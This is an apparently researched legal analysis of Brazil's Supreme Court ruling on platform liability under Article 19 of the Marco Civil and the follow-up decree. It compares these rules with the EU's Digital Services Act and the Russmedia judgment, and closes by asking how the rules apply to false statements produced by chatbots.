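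The majority held that Article 19 was "partially" unconstitutional because its general rule did not protect fundamental rights and democracy enough. It called the defect "progressive", by which it meant that Congress made a defensible choice in 2014 that became inadequate as the platforms changed. Justice Luís Roberto Barroso argued that platforms are no longer neutral intermediaries, because their algorithms decide which posts people see. Justice Alexandre de Moraes went further, saying that self-regulation had failed and that the companies only posed as neutral, according to Correio Braziliense's *Moraes* (2025).

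Speed was another reason, since a post can reach millions of people before a judge reads the claim. Cortez and Pilati add that suing takes money and evidence, which a woman facing a harassment campaign may not have. They also cite the attacks of 8 January 2023, when a crowd that had organised largely on social networks and in messaging groups stormed the government buildings in Brasília. In their reading, the legislators of 2014 had disputes between individuals in mind and did not foresee platforms being used this way.

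The justices in the majority disagreed among themselves about insults and defamation. Toffoli and Moraes would have dropped the court-order requirement for these offences too. Barroso wanted to keep it, and Brasil de Fato lists Fux, Cármen Lúcia, Flávio Dino, Gilmar Mendes and Cristiano Zanin as supporting him. Politicians and companies often describe criticism as defamation, so a notice rule for these offences would have given them an easy way to get criticism removed.

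Mendonça, Fachin and Nunes Marques would have required a court order in every case, even the most serious. Fachin considered the order the only constitutional way to reconcile liability with free expression. Nunes Marques argued that the person who posts is mainly responsible and that Congress should make any change. The majority answered that an order issued after a post has gone viral protects nobody. That argument is weaker for a single post, because Article 19 already let judges order removal early in a case, before full argument. It is stronger for campaigns in which thousands of accounts publish versions of the same material, since no victim can sue over each one.

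### Thirteen motions and a final text

The parties and others then filed thirteen motions for clarification, which ask a court to correct obscurities, contradictions and omissions in its judgment. The Court finished deciding them on 17 June 2026. Coutinho (2026), in *STF dá 60 dias para plataformas se adequarem às novas regras*, reported that the justices had negotiated the revised thesis among themselves and approved it unanimously. Fachin, by then the Court's president, announced it. The Court made the decision final immediately, without waiting for the written opinion.

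The justices unanimously approved the compromise as a whole, but its text names those who were outvoted on particular points. Dino, for example, opposed the exception for doubtful cases, while Mendonça and Nunes Marques opposed joint liability. *Informativo N. 074/2026* (2026), a bulletin from the federal appeal court TRF6, reproduces the text.

The thesis has fourteen items. The main rules work as follows.

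| Content or service | What triggers liability | Standard | Provider's defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crimes and other unlawful acts; accounts reported as fake | A notice, with no court involved | Joint liability with the author if the content stays up | Reasonable doubt that the content was illegal, after a careful review |
| Crimes and civil wrongs against honour | A court order | Liability for disobeying the order | Compliance with the order |
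| Identical copies of a post that a court has already found offensive | A notice, from a court or otherwise | Every social network must remove the copies | None stated |
| Private e-mails and messages; closed video or voice meetings; services that do not influence the flow of communication | A court order | Liability for disobeying the order | Compliance with the order |
| Illegal content in paid advertisements and boosted posts, or spread by artificial means | No notice needed | Presumption of fault | Proof of diligent removal within a reasonable time |
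| Seven kinds of grave crime, in mass circulation | No notice needed | Systemic failure | Adequate measures of prevention or removal |
| Marketplaces | Harm to a consumer | The Consumer Code | The defences in the code |

The new general rule, in the top row, extends the notice procedure of Article 21 to almost every illegal post. That procedure was previously an exception for intimate images. Because liability is joint, the victim can pursue the platform without first pursuing the person who wrote the post.

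The presumption of fault depends on how content spreads. A platform approves the advertisements it sells, so the Court presumes that it knew, or should have known, what was in them. Someone who lost savings to an advertisement for a fake investment fund would not need to have reported it. The platform would have to prove that it acted diligently and removed the advertisement within a reasonable time.

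### Systemic failure and the seven kinds of crime

Item 5 of the thesis creates a duty of care, which requires providers to act against the gravest material without waiting for a complaint. The list is closed:

- anti-democratic acts, such as attempting a coup or inciting the armed forces against the constitutional powers;
- terrorism and preparation for it;
- inducing or helping someone to commit suicide or self-harm;
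- incitement to discrimination by race, colour, ethnicity, religion, national origin, sexuality or gender identity;
- crimes against women because they are women, including content that spreads hatred of women;
- sexual crimes against vulnerable people, child sexual abuse material and grave crimes against children and adolescents;
- human trafficking.

A provider is liable under item 5 only for systemic failure. The court looks at whether the provider took adequate measures, meaning those that offer the highest levels of safety for its type of activity, given the state of the technology. If one video encouraging self-harm gets past a good detection system, that is not a systemic failure. The ordinary notice rule applies, so the platform becomes liable if a parent reports the video and it stays online. If the platform has no working system and thousands of such videos circulate, it can be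 liable even if nobody reported them.

The list overlaps with the rule on honour. Among the crimes against women, the thesis cites a paragraph of the Criminal Code that doubles the penalty for offences against honour when the victim is attacked because she is a woman. An isolated insult of that kind falls under both the notice rule in item 5.4 and the court-order rule in item 3.2. The overlap matters for someone like the teacher in the Orkut case, since Cortez and Pilati describe the insults against her as misogynistic. A judge could apply item 5.4 as the more specific rule, but the thesis does not specify which one prevails.

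### Strict liability, dates and elections

Item 11 excludes strict liability "in the application of the thesis". This fits the rest of the scheme, in which a provider can always avoid liability by showing that it acted carefully, but it is in tension with the rule on marketplaces. The Consumer Code mostly imposes strict liability, as ARTIGO 19 noted, so a court has to decide whether a careful marketplace is still liable for a defective charger sold by a third party. The most likely reading is that item 6 puts those cases under the code's strict liability and item 11 governs the rules the Court itself created. The thesis also does not define "marketplace", which could cover a page of classified advertisements as well as a company that handles payment and delivery.

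The new rules apply from 5 August 2025, when the Court published the minutes of its first judgment. They also apply to older posts that stayed online after that date, because the Court made an exception for continuing acts. Cases that had already ended are unaffected. Providers had a further 60 days to put the duty of care into practice. Baker McKenzie, an international law firm, counts this period from 18 June 2026, so in calendar days it ended in mid-August.

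Election law takes precedence over the thesis. A resolution of the electoral court already makes providers jointly liable if they do not immediately remove certain material during the campaign, including disinformation about candidates or voting machines. Lawyers had disagreed about whether that resolution could waive the court order required by Article 19. The organization ARTIGO 19 thinks the thesis supports the view that it can.

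Providers must also adopt their own rules covering a notice system, due process for users, and annual transparency reports on notices and paid promotion. They must maintain contact channels open to non-users and appoint a company with full powers to represent them in Brazil.

### What the June 2026 wording changed

*Brazilian Supreme Court refines its decision on application providers' liability* (2026), by the law firm Trench Rossi Watanabe, concluded that the amendments kept the decision's overall structure. Some of them still change who wins a lawsuit.

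The 2025 wording made providers liable "under Article 21", which provides only for subsidiary liability. The 2026 wording makes the liability joint. People who post illegal content are often anonymous or have no money, so joint liability considerably improves a victim's chance of being paid. In return, providers obtained the exception for reasonable doubt. A provider that keeps a post online after a notice now needs a record of how it reviewed the post and why it had doubts.

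The Court also replaced the phrase "presumption of responsibility" with a rebuttable presumption of fault. ARTIGO 19 had pointed out that Brazilian law has no "presumption of responsibility" and that "presumption of fault" was more accurate, since a provider could rebut it by proving diligence. According to Baker McKenzie, the change rules out interpretations that would make a provider liable without fault. The same item had referred to an "artificial distribution network (chatbot or robots)", which could have meant automated accounts, recommendation algorithms or generative AI. The item now refers to artificial mechanisms for the "inorganic" spread of illegal content, meaning spread that does not come from real users sharing a post.

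Other changes are narrower. The court-order rule for offences against honour now covers civil wrongs as well as crimes. For e-mail services, the court-order rule now applies only to private correspondence, but it now also applies to services that do not influence the flow of communication. Providers and authors can ask a judge for an interim order to stop a post from being removed under the duty of care. The Court also acknowledged that the president can regulate the subject by decree and assign supervision to federal bodies, as the government did with two decrees in 2026.

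### What the Court left undefined

Baker McKenzie lists three proposals that justices discussed but did not adopt: detailed requirements for a valid notice, a test of "manifest" illegality, and deadlines for removal.

The gap on notices affects the most cases. Article 21 requires a notice to identify the material and show that the sender is entitled to complain, and a provider can argue that these requirements still apply because the thesis relies on that article. They suit intimate images, where the person in the picture is the victim and the illegality is usually plain. A notice alleging illegal advertising of a medicine, for example, is harder to assess. ARTIGO 19 proposed requiring the sender to set out the facts, the legal basis and the connection between the post and the alleged offence. It also asked who may send a notice. This could be only the victim, or also public prosecutors,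 civil society groups or anyone indirectly affected.

Justices Mendonça, Nunes Marques and Fux wanted to limit the duty of care to manifestly illegal content, meaning content that is obviously criminal, but they were outvoted. Suppose a user writes after an election that the army "must do its duty". The post might be a call for a coup, which the duty covers, or a patriotic cliché. The notice rule has an exception for reasonable doubt, but item 5, which sets out the duty of care, does not repeat it. A company that misjudges a few such posts is still fairly safe because item 5 requires a systemic failure, but it cannot know in advance how many misjudgements amount to one.

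The thesis requires "immediate" removal for the seven kinds of crime and removal in a "reasonable time" for paid and artificially spread content. It sets no deadline for responding to an ordinary notice. Two hours may be slow for a live video of an assault and fast for a complaint about misleading advertising, so a single deadline would have suited few cases. But without one, each judge will set a different deadline until higher courts or a decree make them more consistent.

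The final text also leaves open the questions that ARTIGO 19 put to the Court in 2025 about lawsuits over systemic failure: how to measure a failure, who can sue, who receives the money, and whether a platform can lose a second case soon after the first. Nor does it define when a message stops being "interpersonal", which determines whether a WhatsApp group of a thousand people keeps the protection of Article 19.

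### Will platforms delete too much?

ARTIGO 19 predicted in 2025 that companies would remove lawful posts to avoid paying damages, as the Marco Civil's drafters had feared. For example, a platform might receive a notice about a post and think there is a one-in-five chance that a court would find it illegal and award R$10,000, the sum the teacher won. Keeping the post would have an expected cost of R$2,000, while deleting it would cost almost nothing.

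Organised groups could exploit this by sending waves of notices against speech they dislike. The organisation's examples are campaigns for abortion rights and drug decriminalisation, which are lawful but unpopular with many people. It also expected companies to take a celebrity's complaint more seriously than an ordinary user's, even when the ordinary user's was better founded. Where a provider must act without a notice, software will make most of the decisions, and it can mistake satire, or a journalist quoting an insult, for unlawful content.

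The exception for reasonable doubt partly answers this objection. In the example, a one-in-five chance of illegality probably counts as reasonable doubt, so the platform could keep the post without risking the R$10,000. ARTIGO 19 had proposed a similar rule, under which a provider that kept a post on a reasonable reading of the law would be liable only if it later disobeyed a court order. The Court's exception is narrower because the provider has to prove both the doubt and the quality of its review. Reviewing a post also costs more than deleting it. The Court did not adopt ARTIGO 19's suggestions to extend the exception to advertisements and the duty of care, or to give journalism special protection.

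Platforms have a stronger incentive to delete posts involving the seven kinds of crime. If a platform removes a post under item 5 and a judge later restores it, the platform owes the author no compensation. The author must also show that the post was lawful. In a paper in CONPEDI's *Direito, Governança e Novas Tecnologias IV* (2026), a volume of law conference papers, Icaro Neves Costa Gomes treats this as reversing the burden of proof at the expense of free speech. Gomes traces the Court's standard for hate speech to a 2003 case, in which the justices upheld the conviction of a publisher of books denying the Holocaust. Judges applied that standard afterwards to a known author and a finished book, whereas platforms must now apply it in advance to posts in bulk, with little guidance on what counts as an adequate system.

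Defenders of the ruling can reply that the closed list contains little lawful political speech, that the new interim orders let authors act before a removal, and that the court-order rule still protects criticism of named people. Platforms also never protected lawful speech neutrally, since they could always delete posts under their own terms of use. These replies answer the fear of general censorship better than the objection to item 5.5, because the Court could have required adequate measures without excusing wrongful removals.

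The prediction remains untested. ARTIGO 19 published its note within weeks of the first judgment, before the Court had released the full opinions, and the note includes no count of removals before and after the judgment. The transparency reports will show how many notices companies receive, but the thesis does not require companies to report response times, the type of content or the outcome, which are needed to detect over-removal. ARTIGO 19 asked for these details.

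It also criticises the thesis for applying to all application providers regardless of size, including non-profit encyclopaedias, scientific archives and free-software sites. A large social network can pay for teams to review notices, but a volunteer-run site may find it safer to close its comments. The new exemption for services that do not influence the flow of communication may protect some non-profit and volunteer-run sites, depending on how judges read it.

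### Did the Court write a law?

The Supreme Court issued a list of crimes, a presumption of fault, reporting duties and a deadline, much of which appears in no statute. A court that strikes down a rule normally leaves the legislature to write a new one. ARTIGO 19 called the result a genuine regulation of application providers by an institution that lacks the means to design public policy. The CONPEDI paper similarly argues that the Court took on a role that belongs primarily to Congress.

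The Court used interpretation in conformity with the constitution, a technique by which judges keep a statute in force but allow only the readings the constitution permits. *O Supremo legislador?* (Cruz, 2025), a study of Toffoli's original vote, considers whether this case stretched the technique into lawmaking. The text of Article 19 gives some ground for that suspicion, because it requires a court order and no ordinary reading of it yields liability without one.

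Cortez and Pilati defend the ruling as a response to an unconstitutional omission by Congress. They argue that the constitution obliges the state to protect fundamental rights, that Article 19 had come to protect them too little, and that Congress had failed to update it. The Court therefore set minimum protections that last only until Congress legislates, which it expressly asked Congress to do. They accept that a statute would be more precise and have more democratic legitimacy, and cite the European and British platform laws as evidence that legislatures can regulate platforms.

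The dispute is over how to interpret Congress's failure to pass a law. Bill 2630/2020, the main proposal to regulate platforms, passed the Senate and then stalled in the Chamber of Deputies. After heavy lobbying by technology companies and a public clash between Elon Musk, the owner of X, and Moraes, the Chamber took the bill off the agenda. The Chamber's president at the time, Arthur Lira, announced a working group that produced nothing. People who see this as paralysis will accept that the Court had to act, while those who see it as a refusal to pass the bill, however unattractive the reasons, will conclude that Congress had chosen to keep Article 19.

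The critics' case is stronger on one point, which is that the Court's rules went further than the bill that deputies had declined to vote on. The bill's last version would have made providers liable without a court order for paid promotion and, only during set periods of imminent risk, for breaches of a duty of care. It also exempted services with fewer than ten million users. The Court's duty of care is permanent, its notice rule covers almost all illegal content, and its rules apply to services of any size. Congress's failure to legislate may justify the Court's intervention, but it does not explain why the Court's minimum rules were broader than the bill.

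The Court could instead have struck down the court-order requirement and said nothing more. Judges would then have applied the general rules on fault in the Civil Code and the Consumer Code, and the results would have been even less predictable for platforms and victims. WILMap expects Congress to rewrite Article 19, guided by the decision. Congress can change the list, the deadlines and the treatment of small services, but would have difficulty restoring the 2014 rule, because the Court has held that the constitution requires more protection than that rule gave.

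## How does the court's rule differ from the EU's Digital Services Act?

The EU's platform law, the DSA, treats platforms' protection from liability separately from their duties of care. Brazil's Supreme Court covered both in one set of rules on damages and asked Congress to write a platform law. A presidential decree then assigned a regulator to supervise platforms.

### When a European host is protected

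Article 6 of the DSA protects hosts, the services that store information at a user's request, such as social networks, video sites and web hosting companies. A host is not liable for an illegal post it does not know about. In a claim for damages, it also loses this protection if it knew of facts that made the illegality apparent. Once it knows, it must remove the post "expeditiously", but the DSA sets no deadline in hours or days.

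Only a neutral host can rely on this protection. In 2011 the EU's Court of Justice held that eBay would lose it for offers that eBay had helped sellers present or promote. In a 2021 case about YouTube, the court held that recommending videos automatically did not by itself give a platform knowledge of their content. Justice Barroso, by contrast, took automatic recommendation to mean that platforms are no longer neutral.

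Hosts often learn of illegal content from notices, which anyone can send under Article 16. The sender must explain why the content is illegal, give its exact location, and normally supply a name and e-mail address. The notice gives the host knowledge only if a diligent host could recognise the illegality without a detailed legal examination. A notice about a fake investment fund would usually pass this test if the financial regulator's warning were attached. A restaurant's complaint that a review is defamatory usually would not, because the host cannot tell whether the food was bad.

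Article 8 of the Digital Services Act bars governments and courts from making a host monitor everything its users post, but they can still order it to act against specific content. In a 2019 case brought by an Austrian politician, the Court of Justice allowed national courts to make Facebook remove copies of a post they had ruled defamatory, along with posts of equivalent meaning. Such an order binds only the host that receives it. In Brazil, a single judgment obliges every social network to remove identical copies once it is notified.

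### Removing liability and creating it

Losing the protection of Article 6 does not by itself make a host liable. Under the DSA's preamble, other EU law and the law of each member state determine liability.

Suppose a post urges people to smash a certain shop's windows. The owner reports it, the network ignores the report, and someone breaks the windows. In the EU, the network has probably lost its protection from liability, but the owner must still show that national law makes it liable, and the result may differ between Portugal and Germany. In Brazil, the court's thesis itself makes the network jointly liable with the post's author, unless the network proves there was reasonable doubt about whether the post was illegal. The owner must still prove the damage and its cause.

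The DSA's one partial exception is Article 54, which lets a service's users seek compensation for losses that the company caused by breaching its duties under the DSA, for instance by having no working notice system. National courts decide how such claims work. The article refers to users, so a shopkeeper without an account might not qualify.

### The risk duties of the largest services

Platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, about a tenth of its population, have further duties. Article 34 requires them to assess the systemic risks of their services every year, and before they launch a feature likely to affect those risks critically. (This systemic risk is separate from the AI Act's term for general-purpose models.) The assessment covers:

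- the spread of illegal content;
- harm to fundamental rights;
- effects on public debate, elections and public security;
- effects on public health, minors, gender-based violence and people's physical and mental well-being.

Article 35 then requires companies to take reasonable, proportionate and effective measures to reduce the risks, such as changing their recommendation algorithms, advertising systems or content moderation. Independent auditors check their compliance each year at the companies' expense. The European Commission supervises these duties and can fine the companies, while national regulators supervise most of the duties of smaller services.

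The DSA's duties also cover lawful content. A platform has to consider how a feed of extreme-dieting videos affects teenagers, even if none of the videos is illegal. Brazil's duty of care covers the feed only if the videos amount to one of the seven listed kinds of crime, such as inducing self-harm. But a company that fails in that duty can owe damages to victims, whereas a failure under Article 35 of the DSA leads first to a dispute with the Commission.

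### What the Brazilian decree added

President Lula signed Decree 12.975 on 20 May 2026, four weeks before the Court settled the thesis. The decree, which took effect on 20 July, amends the regulation that implements the Marco Civil and makes the ANPD responsible for supervising platforms. A companion decree, 12.976, deals with online violence against women.

The decree published in the official gazette, Diário Oficial da União (2026), fills some of the gaps in the court's ruling. A valid notice must identify the sender, the content and the possible offence. The provider must confirm receipt, decide, and give reasons. If it removes a post, it must tell both the sender and the author how to contest the decision. If it keeps the post, it must tell the sender. The provider must also curb abusive notices and take account of satire, criticism and religious freedom. The decree lets the ANPD set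 deadlines and decide who may send notices.

Article 16-C resembles the DSA's risk duties in requiring providers to monitor, assess and manage the systemic risks their activities create or amplify. It has no size threshold, but it requires no annual assessment or outside audit. Companies will not know how much work it involves until the ANPD writes more detailed rules.

Under the decree, the ANPD cannot penalise a provider solely for keeping or removing one reported post, and it cannot send notices about individual posts. It judges how well the provider's whole system works, much as the Commission does. Courts can still award a victim damages over a single post.

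Because the decree came first, it differs from the final thesis in several places:

- For paid advertisements, the decree still presumes "responsibility", the wording that the Court later replaced. BMA's *Novas regras do Marco Civil da Internet entram em vigor* (2026), a law firm's guide, describes this as strict liability. That reading is hard to defend, because the decree excuses a provider that acted diligently and the thesis rules out strict liability.
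- The decree extends the duty to remove identical copies beyond social networks to every provider that carries users' content, which Baker McKenzie notes affects companies that took no part in the lawsuit.
- The decree exempts only e-mail, private messages and closed meetings, and not the other services that do not influence the flow of communication.
- The decree makes the provider prove that its measures against the seven kinds of crime were adequate. The thesis does not expressly assign that burden.

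In damages cases, judges must follow the thesis where the two conflict. It is less clear which version the ANPD would apply in its own proceedings.

### Can a president do this by decree?

Brazil's constitution lets the president issue decrees to carry out laws and to organise the federal administration, but only a law can create new obligations for private parties. The dispute is therefore about whether Decree 12.975 carries out the Marco Civil, as the Court now reads it, or adds to it.

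Four days after the decree was published, three industry associations objected to it in their *Carta Aberta* (ALAI, camara-e.net and Conselho Digital, 2026). They argued that Congress should set the general rules and decrees should fill in the details. They said this decree instead turned parts of a judgment that was neither unanimous nor final into concrete duties. They also warned of excessive removals and of uniform rules for very different companies.

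CGI.br sided with the government. In its *Nota Pública sobre os Decretos nos. 12.975/2026 e 12.976/2026* (2026), it called the decrees a "legitimate and relevant" initiative and welcomed their use of the committee's own classification of internet services. It argued that they posed no risk to free expression, since removals would follow clear criteria and users could contest them. The text does include the right to contest, but the claim about clear criteria was premature because the decree had not settled removal deadlines or who may complain to the ANPD.

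CGI.br's *Ata da Reunião de 22 de maio de 2026* (2026), the minutes of the meeting that approved the note, records that members argued over the word "legitimate". Henrique Faulhaber, a business representative, thought the government had created new law on the basis of a judgment. Cristiane Rauen, from the industry ministry, also wanted to leave legitimacy out. Renata Mielli, the coordinator, from the science ministry, replied that the decree created nothing new and that opponents were using a legal argument to prevent any regulation. But she insisted that the note mention the Court's ruling. Without it, she said, the committee would imply that a president could set platform rules alone, when that is the legislature's role. Her defence of the decree therefore covers only what the Court had already decided.

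The Court strengthened that defence in June when it recognised the president's power to regulate the subject, which Trench Rossi Watanabe reads as a possible acknowledgement of the two decrees. That weakens one argument in the lawsuits against the decrees. Ramalho (2026), in *Moraes analisará decreto de Lula contestado por risco de censura*, counted at least two lawsuits, one before the Supreme Court with Justice Moraes as rapporteur. The claimants argue that the Court had left these rules to Congress, that the government acted before the judgment was final, and that it invented obligations. The association ABLE also complained that the government had not analysed the rules' impact and that they could drive out small platforms, according to Machado da Costa (2026), in *Governo regulou big techs no escuro, diz ação*.

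The claim about invented obligations is strongest against duties found in neither the Marco Civil nor the thesis. For example, providers must send the authorities evidence of any crime they identify, while the DSA requires this only for suspected threats to someone's life or safety. The government's lawyers may also demand the removal of misleading advertising about public policies. Critics object that this lets the government judge the truth about its own actions (Ramalho, 2026, *STF analisa decretos de Lula sobre redes sociais*). The power covers only advertising, but the article does not repeat the exception for reasonable doubt.

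Penalties are another weak point. Article 12 of the Marco Civil sets fines for breaking its rules on data and logs, not for failures in moderation. The decree also refers to the data protection law and the 2025 law on children online, but neither law covers illegal posts in general. A court could therefore uphold the duties but find that some carry no fine.

By June, opposition members of Congress had introduced bills to block the decree (Curvello, 2026, *Decreto de Lula sobre redes sociais enfrenta ofensiva da oposição*). Congress can suspend a decree that exceeds the president's authority, but it had not done so when the rules took effect. Senators were then asking for an urgent vote (Macia, 2026, *Oposição pede urgência para derrubar decreto de Lula contra big techs*). In early September, BMA's guide still described both decrees as in force.

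### Point by point

| Point | DSA | Brazil: thesis and Decree 12.975 |
|---|---|---|
| Services and size | All hosts; extra duties for platforms other than small firms; heaviest duties from 45 million monthly EU users | All application providers; ANPD may adapt the decree's duties to size and risk |
| Trigger | Knowledge, often from a notice | Notice; court order for offences against honour; neither for paid content or systemic failure |
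| Content | Anything illegal under EU or national law; for the largest services, also risks from lawful content | Crimes and other unlawful acts; duty of care for seven kinds of grave crime |
| Monitoring | Ban on general monitoring duties | No such ban; preventive measures against the seven kinds |
| User appeals | Free internal complaint for six months, then certified outside bodies or a court | Reasons and a way to contest, then a court |
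| Transparency | Yearly reports, twice yearly for the largest; audits; public archive of advertisements on the largest | Yearly reports on notices and paid promotion; advertisement records kept for a year |
| Who acts | Regulators; users, for losses from breaches of the DSA; other victims under national law | Victims in court; ANPD |

Brazil's rules are stricter on some points but more lenient on defamation. In Europe, a host can lose its protection from liability after a notice about a defamatory post if the post is plainly illegal. In Brazil, the platform owes nothing until the person defamed gets a court order, so it has less reason to remove criticism of politicians for fear of damages.

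The difference in how the rules treat size matters most to small services. A European platform with fewer than 50 staff and a turnover of no more than €10 million does not have to run an internal appeals system, but a Brazilian platform of that size has to handle contested decisions until the ANPD decides otherwise. The decree also covers search engines and app stores, according to *Brasil* (2026), a client alert from the law firm TozziniFreire. It is uncertain whether the Court meant to include non-profit services. The thesis does not limit the rule to providers that seek profit, but the official summary of the Orkut judgment describes such providers, as NIC.br, which administers Brazil's .br domain names, pointed out in its request for clarification.

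European law has no exact equivalent of Brazil's rule that platforms must prevent seven kinds of crime. The rule requires measures that offer the "highest levels of safety" the technology allows, which in practice will mean scanning posts automatically. Under the Digital Services Act, the Commission can press a very large platform to improve its detection, but Article 8 prevents it from requiring the platform to scan everything.

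Transparency reports are more useful in the EU because they must show notices by type of content, the action taken and the median time it took. ARTIGO 19 asked the Brazilian Court to require these details. European platforms, apart from small ones, also send their reasons for removing posts to a public database, so researchers can study removals in Europe with data not yet available under Brazil's rules.

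The DSA itself also specifies who supervises whom. In Brazil, the ANPD's role depends on a decree, and government bodies may compete for that role. In September 2026, a new Justice Ministry initiative made technology companies fear that the agency would lose influence (Machado da Costa, 2026, *Setor de tecnologia teme esvaziamento da ANPD na regulação das big techs*).

### Does the Russmedia judgment move Europe toward Brazil?

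On 2 December 2025 the EU's Court of Justice decided a case about Russmedia, which runs a Romanian classified advertising website where users could advertise anonymously, free or for a fee (Taylor Wessing, 2025). Someone had posted a false advertisement offering a woman's sexual services, with her photographs and telephone number. Russmedia removed it within an hour of her complaint, but other sites had already copied it. A Romanian court awarded her €7,000, but an appeal court overturned the award because Russmedia was only a host, according to SCL's *ECJ rules online marketplaces are responsible for personal data in user ads*.

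The Court of Justice relied on the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) instead. It held that Russmedia was a controller of the personal data in the advertisements, a company that helps decide why and how to use them. Before publishing an advertisement with sensitive data, such as details of someone's sex life, the site must check that the advertiser is the person described. PwC's *ECJ* explains that if the advertiser is someone else, the site must verify the described person's explicit consent or refuse the advertisement, unless another GDPR exception applies. Russmedia could not use the hosting exemption to avoid these duties. The case concerned the exemption in an older directive, but Heuking's *CJEU denies hosting safe harbour for GDPR infringements* (2026) points out that Article 6 of the DSA now contains the same protection. The DSA also leaves the GDPR intact, so the result should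 apply under the DSA too.

Lawyers disagree about how new the court's rule is. Wilson Sonsini's *CJEU Rules on Online Marketplaces' Liability for User Content Under the GDPR* (2025) calls it a departure from long-standing case law that introduces strict monitoring before publication. Greenberg Traurig's *CJEU’s Russmedia Decision Expands Platform Controller Duties Under GDPR* describes it as a consistent use of the court's broad definition of a controller, with no fundamentally new principle. The outcome was not obvious, though, because the court's Advocate General, who advises the judges, had recommended the opposite in February 2025.

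The judgment brings Europe closer to Brazil for people whose data appear in advertisements. A controller that breaches the GDPR must compensate the person harmed unless it proves that it was not responsible, and the Court of Justice treats this as a presumption of fault. The victim does not have to send a notice first. Brazil's thesis sets almost the same rule for paid advertisements.

Europe went further than Brazil in requiring an online marketplace to check advertisements for sensitive data before publishing them. Russmedia removed the advertisement within an hour, but that did not excuse its failure to check it beforehand. On the same facts, a Brazilian court would probably excuse the site, unless it classed the site as a marketplace under the Consumer Code. Bird & Bird's *CJEU's Russmedia decision* questions whether such checks are feasible for smaller firms and for sites with many advertisements.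 The Court of Justice denied that the checks amount to general monitoring, but a site must scan every advertisement to find the ones with sensitive data.

Fritz and Pfleger (2025), in *CJEU in Russmedia Digital*, expect the judgment to reach beyond classified advertising. Its reasoning about companies that publish users' data for their own commercial purposes could also cover social networks. The judgment still protects only the people whose data are involved. It would not help someone who loses money to a false advertisement about an invented company, whereas Brazil's presumption of fault would.

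### A faked doctor in a paid advertisement

Suppose a social network runs a paid advertisement in which a faked video shows a well-known doctor recommending a cure for diabetes. The network removes it 72 hours after someone reports it. By then a buyer has paid R$5,000 for a treatment that never arrives.

In Brazil, the network would have to rebut the presumption of fault. It could show how it checks advertisers, since the decree requires adequate measures to keep illegal advertisements from being sold. Without a good explanation, three days would be hard to defend for a video it was paid to show. If the defence failed, the buyer could recover the R$5,000 and might get moral damages.

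That claim would exist even if the buyer had paid ten hours before the report. The network would argue that its reasonable time began when it learned of the fraud, while the buyer would argue that it began when the network accepted the advertisement. The thesis does not settle this, and the answer would decide many cases in which victims pay before anyone complains.

Now suppose the buyer lives in Portugal and loses the same amount. The network would rely on Article 6. Being paid for the advertisement would not by itself remove the protection, because the Court of Justice held in 2010 that Google could qualify for it when selling keyword advertisements. The time of payment then matters a great deal:

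- If the buyer paid ten hours before the report, the network is protected, unless it already knew of the fraud from another source.
- If the buyer paid one hour after the report, the network probably still is, because it had hardly had time to act.
- If the buyer paid at hour 60, the network has probably lost its protection, provided the report made the fraud plain. A statement from the doctor would do that. A stranger's remark that the video looked odd might not.

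Even at hour 60, the buyer would need a legal basis for suing. Portuguese law does not readily compensate a purely financial loss unless the defendant broke a rule meant to protect people like the claimant. The buyer could argue that the DSA's notice rules serve that purpose, or claim under Article 54 as a user of the network. Courts have not settled either argument.

The doctor, by contrast, could invoke *Russmedia* in Europe and claim under the GDPR for the misuse of their face and name, regardless of when anyone reported the video. The duty to check identity before publication would probably not apply, because a doctor's face and name are not normally sensitive data. In Brazil, the doctor would do better to complain about the unauthorised use of their image than about damage to their reputation, since the network might respond to a reputation claim by demanding a court order.

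A regulator probably would not act on one such advertisement. If hundreds ran for months, the Commission could investigate whether a very large network had reduced the risks of its advertising system, and the ANPD could examine how the network accepts advertisers. The buyer would not get a refund through either investigation.

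## Do the platform rules cover what a chatbot or image generator produces?

Article 19 of the Marco Civil and the Supreme Court thesis that replaced most of it both concern content "generated by third parties". The DSA protects hosts for information "provided by a recipient of the service", meaning a user. A chatbot's answer fits neither description well, because the user types a question and the company's model writes the reply. Image generators are a more mixed case. A user who asks for a woman in a photograph to be undressed supplies the photograph and the instruction, but the company's system makes the new image.

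No Brazilian or European statute settles who is the author of what a chatbot or image generator produces. The answer affects whether an injured person must first send a notice or obtain a court order, and what that person must prove.

### The company's statement, a defective service or the user's content?

Suppose a parent asks a chatbot about a private music teacher, and the chatbot invents a theft conviction. The parent warns other families, and the teacher loses pupils.

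The teacher could argue that the company made the statement, because it trained the model, wrote the model's standing instructions and runs it, and no other person wrote the sentence. A Hamburg court took roughly this view in September 2025, when it issued an interim injunction against xAI because Grok had falsely written that the campaign group Campact received public money. But nobody at the company decided to accuse the teacher or knew about the answer, and defamation claims often depend on what the speaker knew or should have checked. A court could instead ask whether the company's testing had measured how often its model falsely accuses private individuals of crimes.

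The teacher could also treat the chatbot as a defective service. Brazil's Consumer Code would then impose strict liability, and the teacher could claim as a person injured by the defect, even without having used the chatbot. The company would object that this holds it to a harsher standard than a newspaper, which can defend itself by showing that it checked a story carefully. It would also argue that users know chatbots make mistakes, so one false answer does not make the service defective. This second argument is stronger against the parent, who chose to rely on the chatbot, than against the teacher, who did not.

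The company would prefer to treat the chatbot's answer as the user's content. On this view, a chatbot is a more powerful version of photo-editing software, whose seller is not liable for a forger's pictures. The argument is good when the system only carries out instructions, such as correcting the grammar of an insulting letter. It is weak in the teacher's case, because the parent asked an open question and the accusation came from the model.

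| If the false answer counts as | Brazil | EU |
|---|---|---|
| The company's own statement | Civil Code claim, with no notice or court order needed first; the teacher normally has to prove fault | National defamation law, without the DSA's protection for hosts |
| A defective service or product | Strict liability under the Consumer Code, including moral damages | No claim under the Product Liability Directive for lost reputation |
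| The user's content | Nothing due until the company disobeys a court order, because the harm is to honour | Protection for the company until it knows of the answer, if the service counts as a host |

In the EU the teacher could also use the GDPR, which requires companies to keep personal data accurate and lets people claim compensation for distress as well as financial loss.

The most defensible test is who supplied the harmful element. In the teacher's case, the company's system supplied it. When a user posts a chatbot's answer on a social network, the post is third-party content for that network, however the answer is classified for the chatbot company. The law firm TozziniFreire lists generative AI services among the providers that handle third-party content and so fall under Brazil's 2026 decrees. That classification is easier to accept for a service that displays its users' creations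 in a public gallery than for a private chat, where the user supplies only the question.

### The words the Supreme Court removed

Until June 2026, the thesis named "chatbots or bots" in its presumption about artificially spread content. A victim could have quoted those words to argue that the presumption against the company also covered a chatbot's illegal answers. The final wording leaves out those words. According to Baker McKenzie, the Court wanted to avoid suggesting that using automated technology is unlawful in itself.

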